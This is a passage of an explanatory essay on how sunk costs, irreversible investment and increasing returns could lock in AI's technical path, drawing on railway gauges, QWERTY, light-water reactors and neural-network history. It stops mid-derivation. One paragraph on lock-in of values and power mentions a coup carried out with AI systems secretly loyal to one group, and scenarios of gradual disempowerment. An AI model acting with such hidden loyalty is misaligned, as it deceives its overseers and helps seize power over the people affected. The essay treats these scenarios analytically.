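# How irreversible investment and sunk costs can lock in the path of AI development

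## What lock-in, sunk costs and irreversible investment mean

Lock-in occurs when switching to another option costs so much that people stay with the present one, even if the other would have been better from the start. Economists have studied it since the 1980s, mainly through technical standards such as railway gauges and typewriter keyboards. There is more than one way to build artificial intelligence (AI), but companies are putting most of their money, chips and skilled staff into a single approach, and many of their contracts run for years. These commitments may well be efficient, but they may also make it expensive to switch if a different approach later turns out to be better or safer.

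AI researchers have changed approach before. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, recount that researchers in the 1950s used symbolic methods, which put logical rules into a computer, and that researchers in the 1980s built expert systems around the knowledge of human specialists. Deep learning, in which a network of artificial neurons learns patterns from large amounts of data, made its great advances in the 2010s. Nearly all of today's large language models use one network design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

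To make such a model, a developer gathers a vast body of text and trains the network to predict the next fragment of it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each connection in the network contributed to the error, and the training software slightly adjusts billions of connections. The developer then trains the model further on example answers and on tasks that a program or a person can score. The finished model must run again for every user request. Both training and use consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. GPUs, chips first developed for video games, suit this work because they do many simple calculations at once. A leading developer needs tens of thousands of GPUs or similar chips, often many more, along with fast memory, cables to link the chips, a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. The resulting processing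 power is usually called compute. Much of it belongs to hyperscalers, the companies that run data centres on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

### The terms

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* gives the example of a person who once parted their hair on the left for no particular reason and may go on doing so for life. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and Puffert's *Path Dependence* traces this to the experience of the engineer George Stephenson. He had worked with that gauge on a coal tramway near Newcastle and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many others. Most engineers since then have favoured a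 broader gauge.

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, gives a stricter definition in terms of probability. A process is path dependent if the long-run probabilities of its outcomes depend on its history. A ball on a ridge between two valleys fits this definition, because a slight push at the top determines where it comes to rest. Shuffling cards does not, because after enough shuffles the starting order leaves no trace. In markets, path dependence often comes from increasing returns to adoption, which means that an option, such as a messaging app, becomes more attractive as more people use it. The economist Brian Arthur used a simple model to show how an early lead can then decide the outcome.

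A switching cost is everything a user must spend or give up to move from one option to another. Someone who changes to a different make of phone must buy the handset, pay for some apps again, discard chargers that no longer fit and spend a few evenings learning the menus. When such costs outweigh the gain from moving, the user is locked in. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. Few typists would learn another layout unless they could count on finding it wherever they went. Researchers dispute how much typists lose by staying with QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put the advantage of the rival Dvorak layout at 2 to 6 percent at most, while the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman estimates about 10 percent. Puffert, who reports both figures, accepts that retraining would probably not be worthwhile.

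A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that cannot be recovered, such as the price of a non-refundable concert ticket. A fixed cost is not necessarily sunk. Rent is fixed because it stays the same however much time the tenant spends at home, but a tenant on a monthly lease can stop paying it by moving out.

An investment is irreversible when the owner cannot recover most of its cost by reselling the asset or using it elsewhere. Nobody can dig up a garden swimming pool and sell it, for example. Often the asset is specific, meaning it is worth much more in its planned use than in its next best use. A wardrobe built to fit under one sloping attic roof is specific, unlike a delivery van. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, notes that economists often use fishing fleets as an example of irreversible investment. It also points out that irreversibility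 is a matter of degree, so it is useful to ask how much of the price an owner could get back.

### Rational continuation and the sunk-cost fallacy

Suppose an old system costs 70 a year, with 40 going to capital (the building and the machines) and 30 to running it. A new system does the same work for a total of 60 a year. A buyer starting from nothing would choose the new system and save 10. But an owner who has already built the old system has committed the 40 whether or not it runs. Shutting it down would save only 30, and its replacement would cost 60, so the owner is right to keep it. Replacing it would save money only if the new system cost less than 30 a year, including capital. Liebowitz and Margolis state the general rule that a firm keeps using inferior equipment as long as the variable cost of the old is lower than the total cost of the new. The day the owner pays for the machines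 is therefore a turning point, because changing course costs much more afterwards.

The sunk-cost fallacy is carrying on with something because of what has already been spent on it. If an even newer system cost a total of 25 a year, the owner would save 5 a year by switching. Refusing to switch because scrapping the old machines would "waste" what they cost would be a mistake, since that money is gone either way.

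People do make this error. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90 percent complete, but a rival had just begun selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the remaining funds to finish the plane. A different group of 60 was asked whether to spend a last $1 million to start such a plane, given the same rival, and only 10 said yes. Students told about the earlier spending also rated the plane's chance of success higher, at 41 percent compared with 34 percent.

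Arkes and Blumer also tested this with real money by selling theatre season tickets at either the full price of $15 or a randomly assigned discount. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.1 tickets on average and discount buyers about 3.3. By the second half of the season, the groups no longer differed significantly. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it seems to have been real and to have worn off within months.

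Continuing a project after the original reasons for it no longer hold does not always reflect the sunk cost fallacy. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that taking account of past spending is often rational, because past spending can provide information, affect the investor's reputation, or limit the money and time left. A company that has used up its budget may be unable to start again on something better, and one that drops projects easily may struggle to find partners. Continued investment in an approach to AI is therefore weak evidence of a mistake. Judging whether it is one requires comparing the costs that each option would still involve.

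Rational continuation of this simple kind also ends when the machines wear out, because the choice is then between 70 and 60 again and the new system is the better option. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence for that reason. But the railway gauge of the 1830s has outlasted all the track and rolling stock of that time, because track and wheels wear out at different times and each replacement has to fit whatever is still in service. Neighbouring railways also want their trains to run on each other's lines, so changing gauge alone is unattractive for any one of them. Similarly, an AI chip may be obsolete within a few years, while the software and skills that people have built around it last much longer.

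### What it is worth to wait

If a commitment is hard to undo, there may be value in postponing it. Take an investment that costs 100 and will return either 180 or 40, with equal chance. The average return is 110, so committing now gains 10 on average. Now suppose that the investor can wait until it is clear which return is coming. On good news the investor pays 100 and gains 80. On bad news the investor keeps the money and gains nothing. The average of 80 and 0 is 40, so waiting is worth 30 more than committing at once. That 30 is the option value, or what it is worth to be able to decide later, once more is known. Leaving interest aside, and writing V for the return and E for an average over the possible outcomes, the calculation is:

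E[max(V − 100, 0)] − max(E[V] − 100, 0) = 40 − 10 = 30

The difference can never be negative, because an investor who waits can still do whatever would have seemed best at the start. Its size depends heavily on how irreversible the investment is. If the investor could sell the asset for 70 after bad news, committing now would gain 80 or lose 30, an average gain of 25, and waiting would add only 15. If the asset could be resold for the full 100, waiting would add nothing. The case for delay is therefore stronger for more specific assets, which resell for less.

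Waiting can also be the worse choice. It pays off only if the news is good, so if a rival used the delay to take more than 60 of the 80 the investor would then gain, waiting would cost the investor more than 30 on average, and it would be better to commit at once. Companies in a race may reasonably believe that they are in this position. Waiting also doesn't help if the investor learns nothing from it, and some facts about a technology can be learned only when somebody builds it.

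Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) and Claude Henry (1974) worked out the idea for environmental decisions, such as whether to develop wild land. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994) developed a version for firms. They count the option that an investor gives up by committing as a cost of the investment, like the price of the machinery. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the simplest forms of the two theories have the same mathematical structure. The OECD chapter cites later work by Christian Traeger that treats the two option values as distinct but related.

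It is less clear how much option value matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty did justify more conservation, but ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world, affected the result much more. The same chapter discusses climate policy, where an argument for waiting has to count both the money spent on cutting emissions, which cannot be recovered, and the warming that builds up during a delay, which cannot be reversed.

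### When lock-in is a mistake

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence and illustrate them with the contest between the VHS and Betamax videocassette formats. Users wanted to exchange tapes and rent films, so it helped to own the same format as everyone else. If the two formats were equally good, the victory of VHS was arbitrary but harmless, which is first-degree path dependence. If Betamax turned out to be better in a way that no buyer could have known at the time, the result was regrettable but nobody had chosen badly, which is second-degree. Path dependence is third-degree if people knew enough to see that Betamax was better and had a workable way to adopt it, but ended up with VHS anyway. It is also third-degree if a switch would be worth its cost today but still does not happen.

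These versions of the story are all imagined. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, VHS actually won because its larger cassette held longer recordings, and buyers cared more about recording time than about a compact tape.

Liebowitz and Margolis would class the owner's decision to keep running the 70-a-year system as first-degree. Whether building it was a mistake depends on what the owner could have known at the time. It was an avoidable error if the 60-a-year system was already on sale and its costs were public, but bad luck if that system had not yet reached the market.

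Only the third degree is a clear mistake, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that it happens often, because anyone who knows of a better technology can try to profit from it. A patent owner, for example, can sell below cost to the first users and recover the loss once the technology has spread. An inferior technology wins only if the people who know better pass up that profit and everyone else considers only their own immediate return. This is a serious argument, but it is weaker where nobody owns the better option. A research idea that anyone may read and use often has no owner with a reason to subsidise it.

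Britain's small coal wagons are nearly a counterexample. They stayed in use until the mid-twentieth century, although the economic historian Scott, whose work Puffert summarises, calculated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. Collieries and other firms owned many of the small wagons, and regulation obliged the railways to carry them or pay compensation. The savings would also have been slight until a large share of the old wagons had gone. They were replaced after the state had nationalised both the railways and the mines. But Scott did not work out whether reforming ownership earlier would have been worthwhile, so the case does not quite prove an avoidable error.

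David objects to the whole framing because he defines path dependence by how a process unfolds, whether or not the result is inefficient. Puffert adds that in most of the cases people cite, nobody could foresee the outcome, so a test for avoidable error ignores much of what makes them important. The objection is somewhat persuasive for AI, because a second-degree lock-in would leave people with a worse technology than they could have had, even if nobody was to blame. They would find this out only after the turning point, so any remedy would have to come earlier, while the merits of the alternatives were still uncertain. Klinger and colleagues similarly suggest that policies to preserve a variety of approaches may be reasonable before anyone knows which is best.

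### Lock-in of values and power

Some writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" for something much larger. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, could allow an institution to pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years or longer. In the past, institutions' goals changed because rulers aged and died, foreign powers intervened, or social or technological change favoured new values. AI systems need not age, and exact copies of them could preserve their founders' intentions and carry them out. The philosopher William MacAskill similarly argues that whatever moral values prevail when advanced AI arrives could become entrenched. If these writers are right, even choices that people spend little time on in the early years of the technology could have very large consequences.

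Technological lock-in is more ordinary than lock-in of values or power. It rests on costs, and it ends when the equipment wears out or an alternative is good enough to justify the expense of switching. Lock-in of values or power would rest on somebody's ability to prevent change, even if the change were cheap or popular. The forum post *Here Are The Pathways* gives the example of a coup using AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person or group. Other scenarios involve no plotter. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, reviews scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand over economic, cultural and political functions to AI until they can no longer take them back, and objects that these scenarios leave out the resistance such a process would provoke. A commitment to transformers and GPUs need not lead to any of these outcomes. To argue that it would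 cause a permanent loss of political choice, one would have to show something further, for instance that this approach produces systems people cannot inspect or correct.

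## The light-water reactor: how an early lead can decide a technology

Light-water reactors make up about nine-tenths of the world's nuclear generating capacity. The design was first used to power submarines. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that it dominates largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily, although specialists considered other designs better. The case is useful for thinking about AI because engineers had several workable designs, and nobody could tell how good each would become without spending heavily on it.

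In a reactor, uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. A moderator slows the neutrons, making them more likely to cause a split, and a coolant carries off the heat to make steam. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water as both moderator and coolant. Ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons, so the fuel has to be enriched, meaning it contains a higher proportion of the easily split kind of uranium than natural uranium does. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons, as does heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron. Reactors moderated by either can run on natural uranium, but heavy water is expensive and graphite cores are bulky. Gas-cooled reactors usually combine a graphite moderator with carbon dioxide or helium as the coolant.

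### From submarines to power stations

The Navy wanted a reactor that was small enough for a submarine and could run for a long time without refueling. It cared much less about cost. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, backed a water-cooled design from Westinghouse. The plants that enriched uranium for weapons could supply the fuel. The submarine USS Nautilus first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. The Navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in USS Seawolf, but replaced it with a water-cooled one after it leaked.

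In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency for nuclear technology, began offering them money and research support. The first large American nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. According to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, its reactor was the type Westinghouse was building for submarines. Light water was not yet the clear favorite. Britain had opened a gas-cooled station at Calder Hall in 1956, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power.

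From 1963 General Electric and Westinghouse offered "turnkey" plants, complete power stations sold at a fixed price, with the manufacturer paying for any cost overruns. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) credits these offers with reducing uncertainty for buyers and winning both companies their first full-scale commercial orders. It also cites the fast growth in electricity demand and an AEC demonstration programme meant to create a market as important factors. The manufacturers lost heavily on the turnkey plants and soon stopped offering them, but utilities then ordered dozens of light-water reactors without a fixed price.

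Western Europe followed over the next decade. A 1958 agreement between the United States and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, supported building American reactors there, and German and French manufacturers took licences from the two American companies. France had developed its own gas-cooled reactors but gave them up for light water in 1969. Britain chose an improved gas-cooled design in 1965 and did not open a large light-water station until 1995. Canada, which had natural uranium but no enrichment plants, developed the heavy-water CANDU reactor and exported it to several countries. CANDU is the main rival design still sold, though in small numbers.

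### How a small lead grows

Economists had long suspected that increasing returns to adoption could make a market depend on its early history. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that such a market would go to whichever firm first got a good start, but he could not work out which one. Arthur treated the question as a process in time, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and later in the article that most economists cite, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

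In the model, two designs, A and B, compete to replace an old machine. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, so they cannot wait. Each buys whichever design is worth more to them that day and keeps it. Half of the buyers lean towards A and half towards B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose that a buyer values the preferred design at 10 and the other at 6, and that every earlier sale of a design adds 1 to its value. If a buyers already have A and b have B, the values are:

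| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who prefers A | 10 + a | 6 + b |
| Buyer who prefers B | 6 + a | 10 + b |

At first everyone buys the design they prefer. A buyer who prefers B will switch to A only if 6 + a is greater than 10 + b, that is, if A leads by more than 4. Suppose that seven of the first nine buyers happen to prefer A, which gives A a lead of 5. Even if the tenth buyer prefers B, A is now worth 13 to them and B is worth 12, so they buy A. The lead grows to 6, which strengthens the next buyer's reason to choose A, and nobody buys B again. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than 4 ahead.

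Until then, each sale moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, and the lead must eventually pass 4. Nine buyers of the same type in a row are always enough, even if the other design was 4 ahead when they began. The chance that the next nine are all alike is 2 in 512, or 1 in 256. The chance that k such groups of nine pass without lock-in is therefore at most (255/256)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. On average, lock-in takes only 25 buyers.

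Even an observer who knows all the values cannot predict the winner. Stronger preferences only change the odds. If buyers who prefer A valued B at 2 instead of 6, B would need a lead of 9 to win them over, while A would still need a lead of only 5 to win over buyers who prefer B. A would then have a 9/14 chance, or about 64 percent, of taking the market.

The result depends on increasing returns. If earlier sales add nothing to a design's value, everyone keeps buying the design they prefer and the market splits almost evenly. After 10,000 sales, one design would typically lead by about 100, putting A's share about half a percentage point from 50%. If each sale lowers a design's value by 1, buyers turn to whichever design is behind, and neither can lead by more than 5. Arthur gives hydroelectric power as an example of diminishing returns, because the best dam sites are used first.

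Even increasing returns don't always cause lock-in. If a design stopped improving after three sales, its lead could add at most 3 to its value. Buyers whose preference for the other design was worth 4 would still choose it, and the two designs would share the market. Canada's position was somewhat similar. It had no enrichment plants, so a reactor that ran on natural uranium had an advantage that American experience with light water did not outweigh.

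Timing also matters for policy in the model, because the subsidy needed to persuade a buyer who prefers B to stay with B grows with A's lead. When A leads by 5, a subsidy of just over 1 would be enough. When A leads by 50, it would have to exceed 46. The turning point comes when the lead first passes 4, although that sale would not look unusual to the people involved.

In this example neither result is worse overall, because the two groups of buyers mirror each other. Arthur's 1989 article gives another example in which the result can be worse. All buyers are alike, and the first would get a payoff of 10 from A but only 4 from B. B improves faster with sales and would be the better design after about thirty, but nobody buys it. The first buyer chooses A, and each later buyer does the same because A has improved with use while B is still untried.

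### When nobody knows which design is best

Unlike the buyers in Arthur's model, utilities in the 1960s did not know exactly what each design was worth to them. Cowan's 1991 model, which Liebowitz and Margolis summarise, accounts for this uncertainty. In it, each trial of a technology improves the technology and makes people less uncertain about its merits. Both effects favour whatever people are already using, so the better technology can lose without anyone discovering that it was better.

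Suppose that every plant of design A yields 8, while each plant of design B is equally likely to yield 6 or 14, for an average of 10. If the first B plant yields 6 and later buyers judge by results so far, they all choose A, and nobody learns that B is better on average. Each buyer has chosen sensibly on the evidence available. Another trial of B would be risky for the buyer who paid for it, while most of the benefit would go to later buyers.

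A government that cared about all the later buyers would pay for more trials. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that Cowan's model describes an error that could in principle be corrected, but say nobody can define the "better" technology independently of what people have learned so far. The AEC did pay for some variety, including a sodium-cooled plant in Nebraska and an organic-cooled one in Ohio, which used an oily liquid instead of water. Both had technical trouble and closed within a few years. It is hard to say whether those trials were long enough, since early water-cooled reactors also had faults, which the Navy paid to correct.

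### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known argument about whether such lock-in does harm concerns the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, gave three reasons why the QWERTY layout survived. Typists' skills had to match the machines in offices, training became cheaper and more useful as more people learned the same layout, and typists could not easily unlearn it. Similar conditions hold for reactors, because operators, fuel factories and safety rules have to suit the design. David concluded that the market had settled too early on the wrong system. He cited a wartime US Navy experiment suggesting that retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout would pay for itself within about ten days.

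Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their later article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes the Navy experiment, after they had found a copy of the report. Fourteen typists practised on Dvorak machines for 83 hours and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 retrained on QWERTY and gained 28 percent. But the report compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. A later researcher also reported that August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the layout, had conducted the experiment himself. These problems seriously weaken the strongest evidence for Dvorak, although they do not prove that the layouts were equally good.

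The original choice of QWERTY also seems to have been less accidental than David suggested. Early typewriters had metal bars that tended to jam when two neighbouring bars moved in quick succession. Kay, in *QWERTY and the search for optimality*, tested the layouts on a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain. Neighbouring bars would have moved in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak. QWERTY was therefore a good solution for the machines of the 1870s, though this doesn't settle whether typists should have kept it after machines stopped jamming.

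Some experimental evidence suggests that markets can escape an inferior standard. *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009) reports a laboratory study in which people chose between competing platforms. In sixty runs they never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a large head start. But trying another platform in a laboratory is quick and cheap, whereas a utility must spend years building another reactor to try it.

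Liebowitz and Margolis want proof that people passed over a better option that was known and workable, which they call third-degree path dependence. They are especially doubtful about claims that a neglected technology would have done better with more investment. For example, they say nobody can prove or disprove that a century of spending on batteries would have made electric cars better than petrol ones.

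David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that the critics had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. He argued that economic theory gives no reason to expect the best option to win under increasing returns, so anyone who believes it did should have to show it. He also considered it circular to argue that a better option cannot exist because somebody would already have profited from it. And he asked why critics focused on a minor example instead of others, such as light-water reactors, which he regarded as clearly inferior.

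A hostile blog post, *In the Church of Path Dependence* (2013), quotes a short reply Arthur made in a 2013 comment. He wrote that the real question is whether markets can lock in to inferior outcomes, and that QWERTY is only a rallying point. A reader of the post quotes the economist Brad DeLong, who argued against the critics that if nobody knows which keyboard is best after more than a century, the market has failed to produce a useful piece of information. That fits Cowan's model well, although if the keyboards differ by only a few percent, finding out which is best may not be worth the expense.

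David's point about the burden of proof is persuasive, but it only removes the presumption that the winning technology was the best. Showing that light water is inferior, and that people lost something by adopting it, takes separate evidence. More such evidence exists here than for most neglected technologies, because Britain and Canada built the alternatives.

### How the rival reactors performed

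One simple measure is the capacity factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. In the early 1980s Canada's heavy-water reactors had some of the highest capacity factors in the world, partly because operators can refuel them without shutting them down. American light-water reactors averaged less than 60 percent. Someone comparing the designs then could reasonably have concluded that the United States had chosen badly.

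The comparison later changed. A pressure tube burst at Canada's Pickering station in 1983, and the reactors there needed long and expensive repairs. In 1997 Ontario's state-owned utility decided to shut seven of its reactors because of maintenance and management problems, though most eventually returned to service. Meanwhile the American average rose to about 90 percent by the early 2000s, mostly with plants that had been running in the 1980s. Operators had learned to refuel faster and avoid unplanned shutdowns.

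Gas-cooled reactors have a weaker record. Some of Britain's early ones ran for more than forty years, but Dungeness B, the first plant ordered with the improved design, was ordered in 1965 and delivered no electricity until 1983. At Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, water repeatedly leaked into the core of a helium-cooled reactor, which closed in 1989 after about a decade of commercial service. These failures weaken the case that utilities passed over a better design. They are not conclusive, because there was only one other plant of Fort St. Vrain's type and size, while utilities could learn from hundreds of light-water reactors.

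The turnkey offers complicate Liebowitz and Margolis's argument that subsidies to early users help the better technology to win. General Electric and Westinghouse subsidised their first users, but for the design in which they had the most experience, and the Navy had paid for much of that experience. A company with a better but less developed reactor would have had to fund years of development as well as discounted early sales. General Atomic, which built Fort St. Vrain, did win orders for larger gas-cooled plants in the early 1970s, but the customers cancelled them as the market for new reactors collapsed.

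The reactor case is good evidence that history can decide which technology wins. The Navy chose light water for reasons that had little to do with cheap electricity, and its choice gave the design a lead that strongly influenced later buyers. The evidence that light water was a worse design than the alternatives is much weaker. Approaches to AI would be similarly difficult to compare, because the one that has received the most money and skilled staff will probably perform best at the time, even if another might have been better with the same investment.

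### Reactors for data centres

AI data centres' demand for electricity has brought new customers to some of the rival designs. In 2024 Amazon invested in X-energy, which is developing a helium-cooled reactor, and Google agreed to buy power from reactors that Kairos Power plans to cool with molten salt. In August 2025 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, agreed to take up to 50 megawatts from a Kairos plant to help supply Google's data centres. In January 2026 Meta agreed to support two sodium-cooled reactors from TerraPower, with rights to the output of up to six more, and made a separate agreement with Oklo, which is also developing sodium-cooled reactors. None of the four developers had run a commercial power station when it made its agreement.

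Unlike most utilities, these customers have a lot of money, want new power supplies quickly, and care less about a higher electricity price than about a shortage. They can therefore pay for early plants that a utility would find hard to justify to its regulator. In Arthur's model, their spending would count as a subsidy to a design that is behind, and in Cowan's it would pay for trials that nobody else wants to fund.

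But much of the money is still going to light-water reactors. Microsoft's 2024 agreement to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island and Google's 2025 agreement to restart the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa both involve them. The existing plants from which Meta agreed in January 2026 to buy power also use light-water reactors. In October 2025 the US government and the owners of Westinghouse announced a plan for at least $80 billion of new reactors, based on Westinghouse's light-water designs. Some of the new small reactors, including General Electric and Hitachi's BWRX-300, use light water too.

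Fuel is another obstacle. The X-energy, Kairos, TerraPower and Oklo designs need uranium enriched to higher levels than ordinary light-water fuel, and few factories can supply it commercially. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut off the expected source, TerraPower announced that its first plant would be delayed by at least two years. Companies hesitate to build fuel factories without reactors to supply, but utilities are reluctant to order those reactors until they have a reliable source of fuel.

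The agreements of 2025 and 2026 have therefore only partly reopened the choice of design. Several rivals again have customers willing to pay for a first plant, but most of the agreements depend on licences, financing and construction that could still fail. Even a successful first plant would leave light water with a lead of several hundred reactors. To overcome that lead, a rival would probably need enough repeat orders to bring its costs down, which the demonstration reactors of the 1960s never received.

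## Neural networks from 1969 to 2012: an approach nearly abandoned, then dominant

Neural networks are a better test of what neglect does to a technology than sodium-cooled reactors, because nobody knows how good those reactors would be by now if they had received the funding that went to light-water reactors. Most American researchers gave up on neural networks in the 1960s, a few people kept working on them, and after 2012 they became the dominant approach to AI. It is still disputed whether a lack of support held them back or nobody could have made them work much sooner.

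### Rosenblatt's perceptron

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, or weight. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed one of the first, the perceptron, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s. Fixed wires connected a grid of light sensors to a layer of "association units", and adjustable connections linked those units to an output unit. The output unit added up the weights of the active connections and fired if the total passed a threshold.

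The training procedure raised the weights of the active connections if the output unit failed to fire when it should have, and lowered them if the unit fired when it shouldn't have. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights could sort the pictures correctly, this method would find one after a finite number of corrections.

The US Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid for the perceptron project and presented it to the press in July 1958. In a computer simulation, the perceptron correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a later machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Olazaran (1991) shows in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that Rosenblatt was more careful in his technical work. In 1962, Rosenblatt listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to tell a figure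 from its background.

One simple task shows the difficulty. Take an output unit connected directly to two inputs, and suppose it should fire when exactly one of them is on, a rule called "exclusive or". With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, it has to meet four conditions:

| Inputs that are on | Output unit should | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | stay silent | 0 ≤ t |
| First only | fire | w₁ > t |
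| Second only | fire | w₂ > t |
| Both | stay silent | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights work.

An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose this "hidden" unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. If each input also connects directly to the output with a weight of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5, the total is 0 with no inputs on, 1 with only one on, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 with both on. Engineers knew this by 1961, but they had no reliable way to train hidden units. When the output was wrong, they could not tell which earlier connections had caused the error.

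### What the 1969 book proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured symbolic AI, spent several years at MIT on a mathematical study of the perceptron, published in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. A perceptron with a separate association unit for every possible picture can learn any classification, because it is then just a list of answers. Minsky and Papert therefore studied perceptrons whose association units were each connected to only part of the grid. They proved that such a perceptron could not determine whether the number of active sensors was odd or even. It also could not determine whether a figure was in one piece, unless the units were connected to more and more sensors as the grid grew. An ordinary computer program can do both by checking the grid point by point.

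These results apply to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. For networks with more layers, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called checking this judgment an important research problem. O'Toole (2026), in *Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, calls it the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. The judgment was more reasonable in 1969, because several groups had already tried and failed to train such networks.

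Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that the book treated an early, temporary version of the perceptron as the finished design. Many readers nevertheless took the book as a case against the whole approach. They may not have read it closely. Liu's *Reading Perceptron Book* quotes Minsky as saying in 1994 that people often cited the book but never read it.

### Why researchers left the field

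Two of the three main American neural network groups had moved on by about 1966, before the publication of the book that is often said to have killed the field. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had tried repeatedly to train networks with several layers. It turned to adaptive filters, where a training method it had developed for neural networks worked very well, first in antennas and later in modems. The group at Stanford Research Institute was running out of money and ideas. It hired a former student of Minsky's to teach it LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and then spent up to two years persuading the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to fund a mobile robot. Minsky had been making his arguments in public since the late 1950s, so they may have influenced these decisions, but both groups also had good technical reasons to leave.

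ARPA's choices probably did more harm to neural networks than the book. The agency provided about 75 percent of US funding for AI for ten years from 1964, and concentrated it on a few centres of symbolic AI. Those centres had the best computers, and their students learned to use the software written there. Each symbolic project made the next one easier, which resembles the increasing returns in Arthur's model. By contrast, the neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute had no computer for simulations until 1964.

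Rosenblatt could not get money on that scale. Marvin Denicoff, an ONR official, told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions. A Cornell colleague remembered Rosenblatt's grants as larger, at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, but said they disappeared after Congress required military research to show direct military relevance. Papert later acknowledged that he and Minsky wrote their book partly because they thought research money was being wasted on neural networks. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

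Olazaran (1996) argued in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that symbolic AI had become an established institution with its own system for distributing resources, and that this was why people came to see *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks had no future. The evidence about money and computers supports this. But Olazaran's thesis assumes that technical superiority cannot explain how a scientific controversy ends, so it is weaker evidence about whether neural networks would have succeeded with more support. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, thought that building a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Denicoff also doubted that more money would necessarily have brought more progress.

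The report that the mathematician James Lighthill wrote for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973 came too late to explain the American decline in neural network research, though it is another common explanation. The cuts that followed the report fell mainly on robotics. Lighthill gave computer models of the nervous system as much attention as symbolic AI, and thought their success would depend on close ties with psychology and neurobiology. Researchers such as Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Stephen Grossberg in the United States continued to study neural networks through the 1970s, though outside the main centres of AI.

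### Backpropagation and the second decline

Backpropagation supplied the missing way to train hidden units. A perceptron's units either fire or stay silent, so a slight change to an early weight usually leaves the output unchanged and gives no clue about how to improve it. Backpropagation needs units that respond smoothly instead. In the simplest case, an input x passes through weight w to a hidden unit, whose response is h = s(wx), where s is a smooth curve. That response passes through weight v to the output, y = s(vh). If the correct output is d and the error is E = ½(y − d)², calculus gives:

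dE/dw = (y − d) · s′(vh) · v · s′(wx) · x

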